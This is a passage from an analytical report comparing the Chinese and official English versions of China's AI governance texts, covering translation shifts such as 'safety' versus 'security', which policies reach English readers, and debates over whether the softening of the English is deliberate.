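The timetable could explain much of this. TC260 releases each edition at a cybersecurity week with a fixed date, and the Cyberspace Administration attached the English version to its announcements of both 1.0 and 2.0. Unless the Chinese text was finished long before its release, the translators must have worked from drafts or very fast. Inconsistencies like "secondary" and "derivative" are weak evidence of haste on their own, because several people dividing up the document would produce them without rushing. A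 misspelling on a contents page is better evidence, since anyone giving the document a final read would have started there.

This affects how much readers can infer from a single English word. The Initiative's English text is short, and several state bodies reissued it unchanged, so there were many chances to notice its wording. In the Framework, "uncontrolled risks" or "will be required" may just be one translator's hasty choice. The modal verbs "may", "can" and "could" deserve a little more attention as a group because they recur across the editions, but translators' habits are enough to explain most of them.

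## Do later diplomatic texts on AI follow the same pattern?

China followed the Initiative with three more diplomatic texts on AI: the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (July 2024), a plan to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure (September 2024), and the Action Plan (July 2025). Their official English versions stay much closer to the Chinese than the Initiative's does. None of them omits a duty like the one to accept another country's jurisdiction. The most noticeable differences in substance are words the translators added.

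China's UNCTAD collection has all three texts in both languages. The word 积极 ("actively"), which translators often cut, appears 17 times in the three Chinese texts, and the English versions translate it every time (as "active", "actively", "proactive" or "positive"). By contrast, the English version of the Initiative omits it from the clause about a UN body for AI.

### The Shanghai Declaration

The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued the Declaration on 4 July 2024. The city's foreign affairs office posted the English text the next day as *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) credited the Declaration to the city. The Declaration has no list of signatories and doesn't define its "we".

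That makes the translation of 愿, "be willing to", more important. The Chinese uses it six times, and the English translates it as "agree to" four times, "resolve to" once and "will" once. The English also adds "agree to" three times and "decide to" once where the Chinese has only a bare verb. Agreeing takes at least two parties, so the English reads like the outcome of a negotiation, while the Chinese reads like a statement of goodwill. The difference is one of degree, but it could also mislead a reader about what kind of document this is.

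One pledge is narrower in English. The Chinese version calls for jointly combating the manipulation of public opinion and the spread of false information, while the English version covers only "the use of AI" for those purposes. The difference is substantive by Mokry's definition, and the Chinese version would be more useful to a government seeking support for a general campaign against "false information". The translator was probably just making the context explicit, since the whole document is about AI.

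The Declaration also proposes using AI to prevent AI risks. The Chinese text places this *under* human decision-making and oversight (在人类决策与监管下), while the English uses "on the basis of", which is slightly looser.

In both versions, the clause on supplying AI to other countries calls for obeying the receiving country's laws and respecting its social system, religion and culture. Neither version mentions accepting that country's jurisdiction, a duty that was in the Chinese Initiative but omitted from the English one.

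### The capacity-building plan

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All" at the UN in New York in September 2024. Its Chinese title translates roughly as "Inclusive Plan for AI Capacity-Building". The plan lists five goals and ten actions China offers to take. Its most specific promise, ten more workshops by the end of 2025, is the same in both versions.

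The English version of the plan adds "fellow" before "developing countries" ten times, where the Chinese has only 发展中国家 ("developing countries"). "Fellow" implies that China is a developing country, a status that matters in trade and climate talks because developing countries usually have lighter obligations. The difference is substantive because the Chinese version doesn't make that claim. The claim would hardly surprise a Chinese reader, though, since China has long described itself this way.

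The word added in the English title may have carried over into the Russian one. China sent the plan to the UN in October 2024, and the UN's Russian version of the covering letter is marked "Original: English", as the Initiative was. The title in the Russian letter translates the English phrase "for good and for all", not the Chinese.

The other differences are smaller. In the Chinese text, China supports a UN framework for assessing AI *safety* risks (安全风险), while the English has only "AI risk assessment" and omits "safety" again in the next sentence. Without the heading above it, which is about safety, the English would cover any risk, including bias or lost jobs. The Chinese text offers help with training to developing countries, while the English offers it to "other countries, especially fellow developing countries". The English also translates the diversity of civilizations (文明多样性) as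 "cultural diversity", a more familiar phrase abroad.

### The Action Plan

China's foreign ministry posted the English version on the day of release, according to its own page. Apart from the opening claim that AI "is" a public good, the English follows the Chinese closely through thirteen points on subjects such as data, energy and open-source software. It even keeps the qualification that only "non-sensitive" technology resources should flow openly, which a translator trying to please foreign readers might have dropped.

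Under point 11, China supports two new UN bodies. The English version calls one of them the "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI", while the Chinese leaves out "independent" (国际人工智能科学小组). The English name is the panel's full UN name, so the translator may have just looked it up. But the panel's independence is a substantive point, and someone reading the plan in Chinese wouldn't know that China had endorsed that independence.

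Point 9, on governments' own use of AI, contains a less obvious change. In the Chinese, data and privacy protection should be strictly *complied with* (严格遵守), presumably by public bodies, since the paragraph is about them. The English has "strictly enforce", which usually means making others obey a rule, so it weakens what may be the plan's clearest restraint on governments. "Enforce" could still cover governments' own departments, and the change looks more like a careless choice of verb than a deliberate one.

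The English version of point 13 implies broader participation in the heading but narrows it in the text below. The heading translates 多方参与 (participation by many parties) as "multi-stakeholder". In internet governance, that term implies that companies and civil society share in decisions, and Chinese has a separate expression for it, 多利益攸关方, which the Initiative uses. In the text below the heading, "all kinds of entities" (各类主体) becomes "relevant entities", which doesn't specify who is relevant.

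### Changes that exist only in English

The translators handled the missing subjects of the Chinese sentences differently in each text. The Action Plan mostly uses "we need to", where the Initiative used "we should". The capacity-building plan states its goals as bare commands, such as "Improve" and "Promote", which is closest to the Chinese. Anyone tracking China's commitments through the English alone would see changes that aren't in the Chinese.

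| Chinese | Close translation | Declaration | Capacity-building plan | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 推动数据……自由流动 | promote the free flow of data | "We agree to … promote" | "Jointly promote" | "We need to … facilitate" |
| 探索构建 (a global data-sharing platform) | explore building | – | "explore the possibility of the establishment of" | "explore the construction of" |
| 愿 | be willing to | "agree to", "resolve to", "will" | "ready to" | – |
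| 遵守……国际法 | comply with international law | "observing" | – | "complying with" |

In English, free data flows seem to change from something "we" had agreed on in 2024 to something "we" still needed to do in 2025. The data-sharing platform seems to be a remote possibility in the 2024 English and closer to a project to build one in 2025, though the Chinese phrase is identical in both years.

The last row shows a real improvement on the Initiative, whose English had only "respect" for international law.

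### Complaints about blocs and export controls

None of the three later texts, in Chinese or English, repeats the Initiative's complaints about exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. Their criticisms are much milder, and all of them appear in the English versions. The Declaration opposes "technical barriers" and "discriminatory and exclusive data training". The capacity-building plan calls for "true multilateralism", a phrase that Chinese diplomats often use to criticize Western alliances. The Action Plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

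China was still criticizing technology restrictions in 2024. In a Chinese commentary on that year's conference, Xinhua wrote that China firmly opposes "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), an American term for tight controls on a narrow set of technologies. The commentary then criticized monopolies and unilateral sanctions in nearly the same words as the Initiative, before quoting the Declaration's much milder line about barriers. The sharper criticism also appeared in English. Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024) put Wang Yi's warning that AI should not be a tool for maintaining hegemony in its headline and opening line.

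So the drafters kept the complaints out of these documents before translation and left them for speeches and the press. Comparing the Chinese and English can't reveal this softening, because the two versions match.

English quotes from Xi's speech at the 2026 conference also contain no complaints. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Xi wants "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Daily News, 2026), a report from Botswana, quotes him on "an important milestone in the history of AI development". But journalists chose these few lines, which don't show what else Xi said or how well the English matches his Chinese.

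### "Safety" or "security"

The Initiative and the two Shanghai texts share a four-part formula for what AI should be: 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性. The Initiative's English version is "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Declaration uses "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", and the Action Plan repeats that wording. The capacity-building plan uses a shorter form without fairness, which also starts with "Safety".

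The rest of each document shows the same shift in translating anquan.

| Text | Uses of 安全 | "Safety" or "safe" | "Security" or "secure" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative (2023) | 6 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Declaration (2024) | 12 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Capacity-building plan (2024) | 6 | 1 | 2 | both words once, omitted twice |
| Action Plan (2025) | 18 | 12 | 6 | – |

The later translators seem to have generally used "security" for data, networks and software and "safety" for AI itself. All four uses of "security" in the Declaration fit this pattern, as do five of the six in the Action Plan. The exception is in a list of areas for technical standards, "security, industry and ethics". One sentence of the Declaration uses both words, attaching importance to "AI safety, especially to data security".

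The contrast with the Initiative is smaller than it looks in the table. Two of the Initiative's six uses of "security" are in set phrases about security in general, one is in "data security", and one is in the mistranslated "social security". Under the later rule, only the four-part formula and the closing phrase "AI development, security, and governance" would clearly have changed.

Some translators use both "security" and "safety" for anquan. In July 2025, a group of Chinese research institutes launched voluntary commitments for AI companies, which the technology news site IT Home published in Chinese and English. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led the project, so the English is at least close to official. The Chinese title uses anquan once, but the English title is "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments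 Framework". The English text also refers to "security and safety teams" and "security and safety testing", though it uses "security" alone for data and infrastructure.

Translating anquan as both "safety" and "security" everywhere creates another problem. The phrase 安全治理, which means governing safety, becomes "safety, security and governance", as if these were three separate subjects. The group's Chinese name describes a research network for AI development and safety, but its English name is the "China AI Safety and Development Association", which puts safety first. In the Chinese text, the commitments are meant to win the trust of society (社会信任), while in the English they are meant to win "the trust of the international community". This last difference is substantive and unrelated to the translation of anquan.

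Chinese can distinguish "safety" from "security". *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), a statement by China's delegation to the OPCW, the international chemical weapons watchdog, uses 化学安全与安保 for "chemical safety and security", with 安保 (anbao) for "security". None of the three diplomatic texts on AI separates the two ideas this way.

### Why the English changed

International summits are the most obvious explanation. China issued the Initiative two weeks before attending the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. After the summit, "AI safety" was the ordinary name for the subject in diplomacy, and all three later texts use "safety" in their version of the formula. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly also adopted a China-led resolution saying that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy".

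But if the translators were deliberately copying summit language, they did it badly. The Initiative's English version translates 可信赖 as "trustworthy", while the Declaration, published days after the UN resolution, uses "reliable", which is further from the UN's wording. Both also keep "controllability", a regular term in Chinese policy that is not part of the UN's phrase.

Differences between the issuing bodies only partly explain the wording. The Declaration came from a conference in Shanghai and the Initiative's English from the foreign ministry, so a change of translators could explain why they differ. But the capacity-building plan was also a foreign ministry project, and it uses "Safety" too. The issuer may matter more for the industry commitments, where a technical institute used to dealing with both accidents and hackers had good reason to want both "safety" and "security".

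There is also quite a lot of evidence that the wording varies by chance. When ministry spokesman Lin Jian described the capacity-building plan, the English report reposted by NetEase (2024) used "security governance" for the part the plan itself calls "safety". Two days after the Declaration, Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) described China's aims as "safe, reliable, inherently controllable and equitable", which combines the new first word, "safe", with the Initiative's last word, "equitable", and adds "inherently". Sinocism's translator, working from the Chinese Action Plan, wrote "safe" in the formula but "security and control" one paragraph later, where the official English has "safety and controllability". Even in August 2026, Chen and Gu's article reported on a "Safety Evaluation Report" that tested models' "security prevention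 capabilities".

But the later texts reserve "security" for data and software too regularly for chance alone to explain it. The most likely explanation is that "AI safety" had become normal English by 2024, partly because of the summits, and translators adopted it without needing official instruction. This conclusion rests on very few cases, since only one text predates the change and the Action Plan's translators could have copied the wording from the Declaration. Because the Chinese word was the same throughout, the change in the English texts doesn't show that China moved from worrying about security to worrying about safety.

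### Texts that other countries had to accept

China wrote the three texts above, and no foreign government had to approve the English. A government that will be held to a document has more reason to check the translation. The joint statement on AI that China and France issued in May 2024 is a poor test of this, because English was neither side's language. French officials needed the French version to match the Chinese and had much less reason to check an English one.

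China proposed the UN resolution of July 2024, and 143 countries sponsored it, according to the delegation to the OPCW. The English version calls for "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights" throughout the life of an AI system. The capacity-building plan, which China presented two months later as a way of carrying out the resolution, mentions the digital rights of women and children but not human rights in general, in either language. Other countries' involvement therefore seems to affect what a text includes, which is a separate matter from how closely its translations match.

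The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, would be the best test because it's a treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and on 9 November the Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was the first to do so and that the organization now had 38 founding members.

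The agreement's terms determine which languages are authentic. The ministry's English summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), doesn't mention authentic languages. Nor does a Chinese report by Xinhua, which lists the agreement's contents as aims, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. If Chinese and English are both authentic, any difference between the two texts is a legal problem for the members.

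The published summaries already describe the agreement differently. The ministry's English summary refers to AI developing "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction", a close translation of a stock Chinese phrase (朝着有益、安全、公平方向) that IT Home's 2025 report had applied to China's own AI industry. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among the aims, which sounds much closer to UN wording. A Tsinghua professor quoted in Fu's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) said the core objectives include "sustainable AI", a term that appears in the Action Plan but not in the ministry's summary.

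Kazakhstan put the draft agreement online for public comment before the signing. Elgeldina reports in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that the draft restricted the members' cooperation to civilian purposes. Kazakhstan's publication thus gave outsiders a detail that is missing from both Chinese state accounts, the ministry's English summary and Xinhua's Chinese report, though the final text may have changed and short summaries always leave things out. Xinhua's report includes a reassurance that joining won't place "unnecessary" constraints (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. The ministry's English summary omits this, although foreign governments are the ones deciding whether to join.

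## Which AI policies reach English readers only in part, or not at all?

Most of China's domestic AI policies seem to have no full official English version to compare line by line with the Chinese. Foreigners who don't read Chinese therefore depend on short news reports and third-party translations. The choice of what to translate may affect their understanding of Chinese policy more than mistranslations do.

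### A tally of 40 documents

A public list of Chinese AI policies, zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, has 40 entries from July 2017 to October 2026. It tags documents as "Domestic" or "International", but the tags are unreliable. For example, the Action Plan and a 2021 position paper on military AI are tagged "Domestic", though China wrote both for other governments.

The tally below sorts the 40 documents by intended reader instead. A document counts as confirmed only if a Chinese state body is known to have published a complete English text, not just a news summary.

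| Kind of document | Number | Full official English confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| For foreign readers | 9 | 4 |
| Domestic, from state bodies | 29 | 2 |
| Domestic, scholars' drafts of an AI law | 2 | 0 |

The four international texts with full English versions are the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan, the Action Plan and a 2022 position paper on AI ethics. The two domestic ones are versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the Framework, though domestic texts rarely get a full English version.

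Most of the other five documents for foreign readers probably have official English versions, though these are unconfirmed. The five are the military position paper, a submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, the joint statement with France, and two initiatives, one on data flows and one on open-source AI. Among the domestic texts, the 2024 regulation on network data security is the most likely to have an official English version, because it is an administrative regulation and the State Council's rules provide for official translations of those.

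The gap between the two groups is still unlikely to disappear. Even if none of those five has an official English version, the two rates would match only if eleven more of the state's domestic texts had one.

The index also omits the Initiative and version 2.0 of the Framework, both of which have full official English versions. Among domestic policies, it omits the Cyberspace Administration's guidelines on AI models in government offices and an "AI + Manufacturing" plan that CSET has translated. Adding all four would barely change the proportions.

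The index's links to English texts are a poor guide to which policies have English versions. AdinaY's *Update content/policies.json* shows 17 of the index's records as they stood in about October 2024, and only six have an English link. Three of the eleven without one are the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan and version 1.0 of the Framework, all of which have official English versions. The link for the final 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) leads to a translation of the superseded April draft.

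Third-party translators fill part of the gap, having covered about nine of the 31 domestic documents, and possibly more. These include the 2017 national plan, in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), and a draft AI law by a group of scholars led by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun. Some of the translations came late. CSET took about five weeks to publish a translation of the February 2024 security requirements for generative AI, but 15 months for a guide to AI standards from July 2024. Its translation of *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022), a policy on finding practical uses for AI, came out more than three years after the original.

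### The "AI Plus" Opinions

In August 2025 the State Council released its Opinions on "AI Plus", a ten-year programme for using AI in almost every part of the economy and society. These "Opinions" (意见) are instructions to provincial governments and central ministries.

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) seems to have no full official English version. The State Council's English website has a China Daily article of six short paragraphs, *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). A development zone in Tianjin posted a nearly identical text on its investment site and credited it to Xinhua. CSET's translation of the policy is ten pages long and came out four weeks after the Chinese original.

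#### Adoption targets

The English summary is most accurate on the targets. Like the full text, it has "new-generation" smart devices and AI agents passing 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its other wording is milder. In the summary, China "aims to achieve significant progress" in integrating AI into six sectors by 2027, while in the Chinese text, China will be the first to achieve (率先实现) broad and deep integration, or at least take the lead in it.

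Neither the Chinese nor the English specifies what the 70% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* interprets it as more than 70% of people in China. Irene Zhang's *China's New AI Plan* (2025) interprets it similarly but notes that there are no objective metrics for checking whether China has met the goals.

#### Jobs

The China Daily summary has nothing on employment beyond a mention of "people's well-being". The full text has a paragraph on work, which calls for using AI to create new jobs and to fill posts that are dangerous or hard to recruit for, and supports training in AI skills. Its last sentence calls for steering innovation towards areas that could create many jobs and for reducing the blow to employment (减少对就业的冲击).

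The State Council acknowledged in one sentence that AI could put people out of work, but the summary omits it. Zhang considers the sentence weak because it doesn't explicitly instruct any ministry or region to protect employment.

In the same sentence, CSET's translation calls for strengthening "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which implies that AI would do the assessing. The Chinese, 人工智能应用就业风险评估, almost certainly means assessing the risks that AI applications pose to employment. Zhang's article gives it this meaning, as does Xinhua's English version of a jobs policy from a year later that uses the same phrase.

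#### Safety and policing

The Opinions list eight supporting measures. The summary includes five of them (models, data, computing power, open source and talent) and leaves out laws and regulation, the environment for applications, and security. The security item, the last of fourteen numbered items in the full text, covers risks such as opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

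Zhang describes this as a single line item at the very end of an otherwise accelerationist document. That is roughly right, though the section on global cooperation also calls for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and the item on regulation covers security assessments. Zhang quotes an interview in which Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the document, said the drafters agreed that 不发展才是最大的不安全, roughly "the greatest danger is *not* developing".

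The summary's six paragraphs don't mention safety, so a reader can't tell whether the policy ignores safety or puts it first. The policy does address safety, but briefly and late in the text.

The summary also reduces a section on government to the word "governance". The full section covers using AI for public security warnings, policing, "maintaining and shaping national security", and identifying online information more precisely. Foreign readers interested in surveillance or censorship would want to know about these uses.

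A week after the release, a Chinese government website posted a longer English account, Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025). It names all eight supporting measures and ends with a sentence on preventing AI's security risks, so it seems unlikely that anyone was trying to keep the security item from foreigners. It still doesn't mention job losses.

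The choice of which documents to translate in full has a larger effect. Someone who read only the AI texts with confirmed full official English versions would learn that China wants equal rights to AI, a central role for the UN and help for poorer countries, and that it has listed many AI risks. The confirmed official English on China's rush to adopt AI widely by 2030 is a six-paragraph news item.

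### Summaries in both languages

A short English news summary of a policy is better evidence of selective messaging if Chinese news reports on the same policy were fuller. Chinese readers always get the full text eventually, but comparing news reports with each other is fairer.

In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment, and Xinhua reported them in Chinese and, about three hours later, in English. The English report, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), mentions job displacement in its first sentence and covers all six areas of the policy, from training to early warning of job losses. This shows that the subject could be discussed in English, whatever the reason the "AI Plus" summary left out jobs.

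Xinhua's Chinese report has several political lines that the English lacks. One requires party leadership in every aspect of the work, another invokes Xi Jinping Thought, and a third calls for balancing development and security (统筹发展和安全). The English has some business statistics instead. Foreign-desk editors would probably cut such political lines from any policy story, although the one about party leadership shows who is in charge.

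Both reports omit a measure that comes close to telling some employers to slow their use of AI. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the guidelines call for carefully managing the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labour-intensive industries. Xinhua's Chinese summary mentions only the general aim of easing displacement, so the omission can't be meant to hide the measure from foreigners. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news outlet, also published the detail in English.

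Policies meant for foreign readers can also reach them only in part. In July 2026, China released an action plan on international AI ethics at the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists the areas in which countries should act, such as grading risks and governing AI throughout its life cycle, but it paraphrases the plan and never quotes it. A full English text may exist elsewhere, but if not, foreign officials would have no English wording from the plan to quote.

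### The April 2025 Politburo session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. Xinhua's readout of Xi's remarks is a good test of whether English reports drop awkward material, because in it Xi admitted that China was weak in basic theory and key technologies, called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips, and said AI brought unprecedented risks.

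Xinhua's English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), has all three. Posted on 27 April, it follows the Chinese readout almost sentence by sentence. A second English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), appeared two days later with the same content in different wording. CSET's translation, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), came out between the two.

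| Chinese readout | Close translation | Xinhua, 27 April | Xinhua, 29 April | CSET, 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 还存在短板弱项 | there are still shortcomings and weak points | "still gaps and deficiencies" | "deficiencies and weaknesses exist" | (nothing) |
| 具有广泛共识的 | with broad consensus | "with extensive consensus" | "consensus-based" | (nothing) |
| 可以是……国际公共产品 | can be an international public good | "can serve as a global public good" | "AI as a global public good" | "can be an international public good" |
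| 开放共享 | open sharing (of data) | "sharing" | "open sharing" | "open sharing" |

CSET made all the substantive omissions. Its translation leaves out the sentence that names China's weaknesses in AI, skipping from the country's progress to the need to "face disparities head-on", and drops the condition that global rules should have broad consensus. It also misreads an idiom about making good use of technology finance as an instruction to write "financing documents". These are surely slips, since CSET had no reason to hide Chinese weaknesses from American readers and finished the translation within two days of the readout. Omitting the sentence about weaknesses would have looked like a cover-up if the foreign ministry had done it.

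The third row shows the same problem as the Action Plan, whose official English changed "can be" to "is" three months later. Here, one Xinhua version keeps the qualification and the other, published within two days of it, leaves it out. This inconsistency makes the change in the Action Plan look less like the result of a policy.

The Chinese readout isn't a full record either. The Politburo doesn't broadcast its study sessions, and the public gets only a summary of Xi's closing comments, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. If Xi said anything more alarming about AI during the session, the summary left it out.

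### Standards that Chinese readers can't get either

National standards contain much of the practical detail of Chinese AI regulation, such as how a company should check its training data and what its chatbot must not say. CSET (2025) reviewed the standards on generative AI in December 2025 and found that the authorities often published the full Chinese texts months late.

| Standard for generative AI | Public draft | Final version | Full Chinese text public |
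|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security requirements | May 2024 | April 2025 | about June 2025 |
| Security of data labelling | April 2024 | April 2025 | not found by 19 December 2025 |
| Security of training data | April 2024 | April 2025 | not found by 19 December 2025 |

CSET calls this a step backward in transparency. It translated the 2024 drafts of the second and third standards in October and November 2025, more than six months after China had finalised them, because it had no final text. English readers therefore got the drafts, and as far as CSET could tell, so did everyone in China who relied on public sources.

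Foreign messaging can't fully explain why a text is missing even in Chinese. The subject may be part of the reason, since much of the standards concerns content the party objects to, including criticism of its monopoly on power. But the drafts covered the same subjects and had been public for a year. Slow administration might explain the two-month delay. It is a less convincing explanation for eight months, particularly when companies are supposed to follow the rules, though they may have received copies privately.

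TC260, which issued the 2024 technical document that these standards build on, also publishes the Framework in Chinese and English at the same time. English readers can therefore read the Framework's general principles the day they appear, but the detailed rules may not be public in any language.

### Would another government translate more?

Few of the 29 domestic texts have a confirmed English version, probably mainly because governments have little reason to translate instructions to their own officials. The provincial officials who have to carry out "AI Plus" read Chinese, and translating every such document in full would cost money and serve only a handful of foreign specialists.

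China's record would look unusual if Japan or South Korea had put most of its domestic AI guidance into English, but there doesn't seem to be a published count for either country. The pages in *SwissGov-RSD* show that the Swiss government publishes some administrative material in English, which isn't an official language there. They don't show how much, because the researchers collected only pages that had an English version.

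Another test is to compare "AI Plus" with Chinese rules that foreigners have to obey. Foreigners' lack of need for a translation could explain why "AI Plus" has no full official English version, but it would not explain the same gap for those rules. Ministries have had instructions since 2015 to compile English versions of trade-related rules. In October 2026 China proposed changes to its list of technologies that companies may not freely export, and brought in interim registration for some of those exports. Foreign buyers need to understand that document as much as Chinese sellers do. The 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content and on facial recognition matter to foreign companies operating in China. If these texts have full official English versions and "AI Plus" does not, that would suggest that ministries translate what foreigners need. If these texts have none either, the likelier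 explanation is that ministries neglect translation generally.

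## What do the differences show about intent and intended readers?

No Chinese official seems to have explained why the English Initiative omits the duty to accept another country's jurisdiction, or the word "maliciously". Politicians and scholars have argued for years about the motives behind China's official English versions, but mostly those of speeches and phone calls. Their explanations also imply predictions about the AI texts, and some of those predictions are wrong.

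### The dispute over motive

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has made the bluntest accusation. AP's *China tells Rubio to behave himself in veiled warning* quotes him advising people at his January 2025 confirmation hearing to read Xi's words in Chinese because "the English translation is never right". He said this before the phone call in which Wang Yi told him 好自为之 ("behave, or else"), so the call can't have convinced him. In May, The Star's *War of the words* (2025) reported that he had urged colleagues to go back to the Chinese versions of Beijing's statements.

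Rubio's claim is false if taken literally, because many of the statements in Mokry's sample had no differences in the passages compared. His claim was only about accuracy, but Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative in Donald Trump's first term, also alleged a motive. He accused Beijing of "watering down" harsh language in English to influence opinion abroad. *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, a short article in the language-industry magazine MultiLingual, quotes him without giving the date, occasion or full sentence, so he may have meant trade documents in particular or Chinese statements in general.

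MultiLingual also includes the two-track explanation, from Xiaoyu Pu, an associate professor at the University of Nevada. Pu suggests that strong wording in Chinese keeps up political momentum at home, while softer English avoids alarming people abroad. Unlike Lighthizer's charge, this would explain why the Chinese is harsh as well as why the English is mild. If Pu is right, both versions are worded for their audiences, and neither is a plain statement of intent.

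According to the same article, Mokry said that the translations were "carefully crafted" and left China's core policy objectives intact. But Mokry's own summary reports that most differences of degree and substance changed the intentions China signalled, and warns that people who use only the English risk misjudging those intentions. Both can be true, since a translation can keep the goal of changing global governance and still make China sound less hurried about it. Mokry's summary does not take a position on motive and calls for more research.

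Even the phone call to Rubio is a weaker example than it looks. AP found that the foreign ministry had previously translated 好自为之 as "make the right choice" and as "be very prudent about what they say or do". "Act accordingly" is milder than the second of these, but the ministry had no fixed translation. Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told AP that the phrase is deliberately vague so that the speaker can give a warning and stay courteous. If he is right, a vague English translation is fairly faithful.

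Reading the Chinese doesn't settle the argument either. Liu's *War of words* describes an earlier round of the dispute, in which a US author accused China of hiding its ambitions in a "secret code", while the Chinese side accused US officials of manipulating the nuances of a Chinese book on warfare. More recently, a report by the US think tank RAND criticised several prominent China experts, all fluent in Mandarin, for choosing translations that were too hawkish. Pearls and Irritations gives the example of 先手棋, a board-game term that the former White House official Rush Doshi translated as "offensive moves", while RAND preferred "taking the initiative". Foreign translators can therefore slant a text too, so a reader who distrusts the official English can't assume that another translation is neutral.

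### Bell's case for the English version

Corey Lee Bell, of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, says translators in China often describe the foreign ministry's English with an idiom about building a cart behind closed doors (闭门造车) without checking that it fits the road. They mean that no qualified native speaker has properly reviewed it. Bell thinks the ministry takes more care over important messages, and tentatively suggests that large countries get better translations than small ones.

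Bell's main example is a meeting between Wang Yi and Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, in July 2022. The Chinese account used the phrase 要坚持 in listing four points for repairing relations. In Chinese domestic politics, the central government often uses this phrase when instructing local governments, and it can mean roughly "must remain committed to". The official English version translated it as "stick to". Australian media reported four "demands", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that Australia "doesn't respond to demands".

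Bell doubts that China wanted to intimidate Australia, because the threat appeared only in Chinese, which most Australians don't read. Wong described the talks as a first step towards stabilising relations, which fits the milder English version better than the Chinese. Bell concludes that the English can be the better guide to what China told another government, because the ministry writes the Chinese partly to look strong at home. Wong's account is imperfect evidence for this, since Wong also had reasons to present the meeting as a success.

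The English is sometimes harsher than the Chinese. In the official English account of a call with President Biden that same month, Xi warned that people who play with fire over Taiwan "will perish by it". Bell points out that "get burned" would have been enough. He thinks the English was meant to deter Washington, while the Chinese avoided raising expectations at home of a stronger response than Beijing planned. If he is right, the Chinese version was the better guide to what China would do.

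Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to test, because after seeing the texts one can explain softer English as reassurance and harsher English as deterrence. A fair test would require predicting whether the English will be softer or harsher before comparing the versions.

Bell's argument also works best for closed-door meetings, where the two versions are competing accounts of a conversation. The Initiative does not record a conversation. But China gave the UN the English text, and the UN labelled it the original, so the English is literally what China told other governments. The Chinese version remains the better guide to the position officials in Beijing work from.

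### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | If it were the main cause, the English would be |
|---|---|
| Deliberate softening | milder on sensitive points, whichever state body issued it |
| House style | changed in the same routine ways on every subject, with all duties and conditions kept |
| Error | changed in both directions, sometimes in ways that help nobody |
| Different offices | different from one issuing body to another, but steady within each |

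#### Deliberate softening

The easiest explanation to reject is that a central rule requires the English to be softer. The foreign ministry dropped "maliciously" from the Initiative's complaint about supply chains, but TC260 kept the word in the Framework's complaint and also kept "cognitive warfare" and "ideological security". The Cyberspace Administration, which guides TC260, circulated both English texts less than a year apart. If it had been applying such a rule, it would have had to overlook "maliciously" in its own announcement. State media don't follow such a rule either, since Global Times put Wang Yi's warning about AI and hegemony in an English headline.

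The direction of the changes doesn't support the theory. Six of the Initiative's ten differences in degree make the English weaker. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, six or more would weaken the English about 38% of the time. Nine would have been much more suspicious, because nine or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

A narrower version of the theory is still possible, in which only the foreign ministry softens its English, and only when it accuses other states. Bell describes a case that looks very similar, from August 2022, when a ministry spokesman said in Chinese that the United States had "wantonly launched" (肆意发动) wars in the Middle East. The ministry's English said only "launched". The English versions of both this statement and the Initiative keep the accusation about conduct but drop the one about motive. The Initiative's English, for example,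 still opposes "unilateral coercive measures".

This pattern is interesting but rests on very few examples. The two uses of "maliciously" are in the same proposal and may reflect a single decision, and Bell chose the spokesman's remark because it showed a difference in tone. Dropping the word also widens China's objection to cover restrictions with any purpose, which seems unlikely to reassure Washington.

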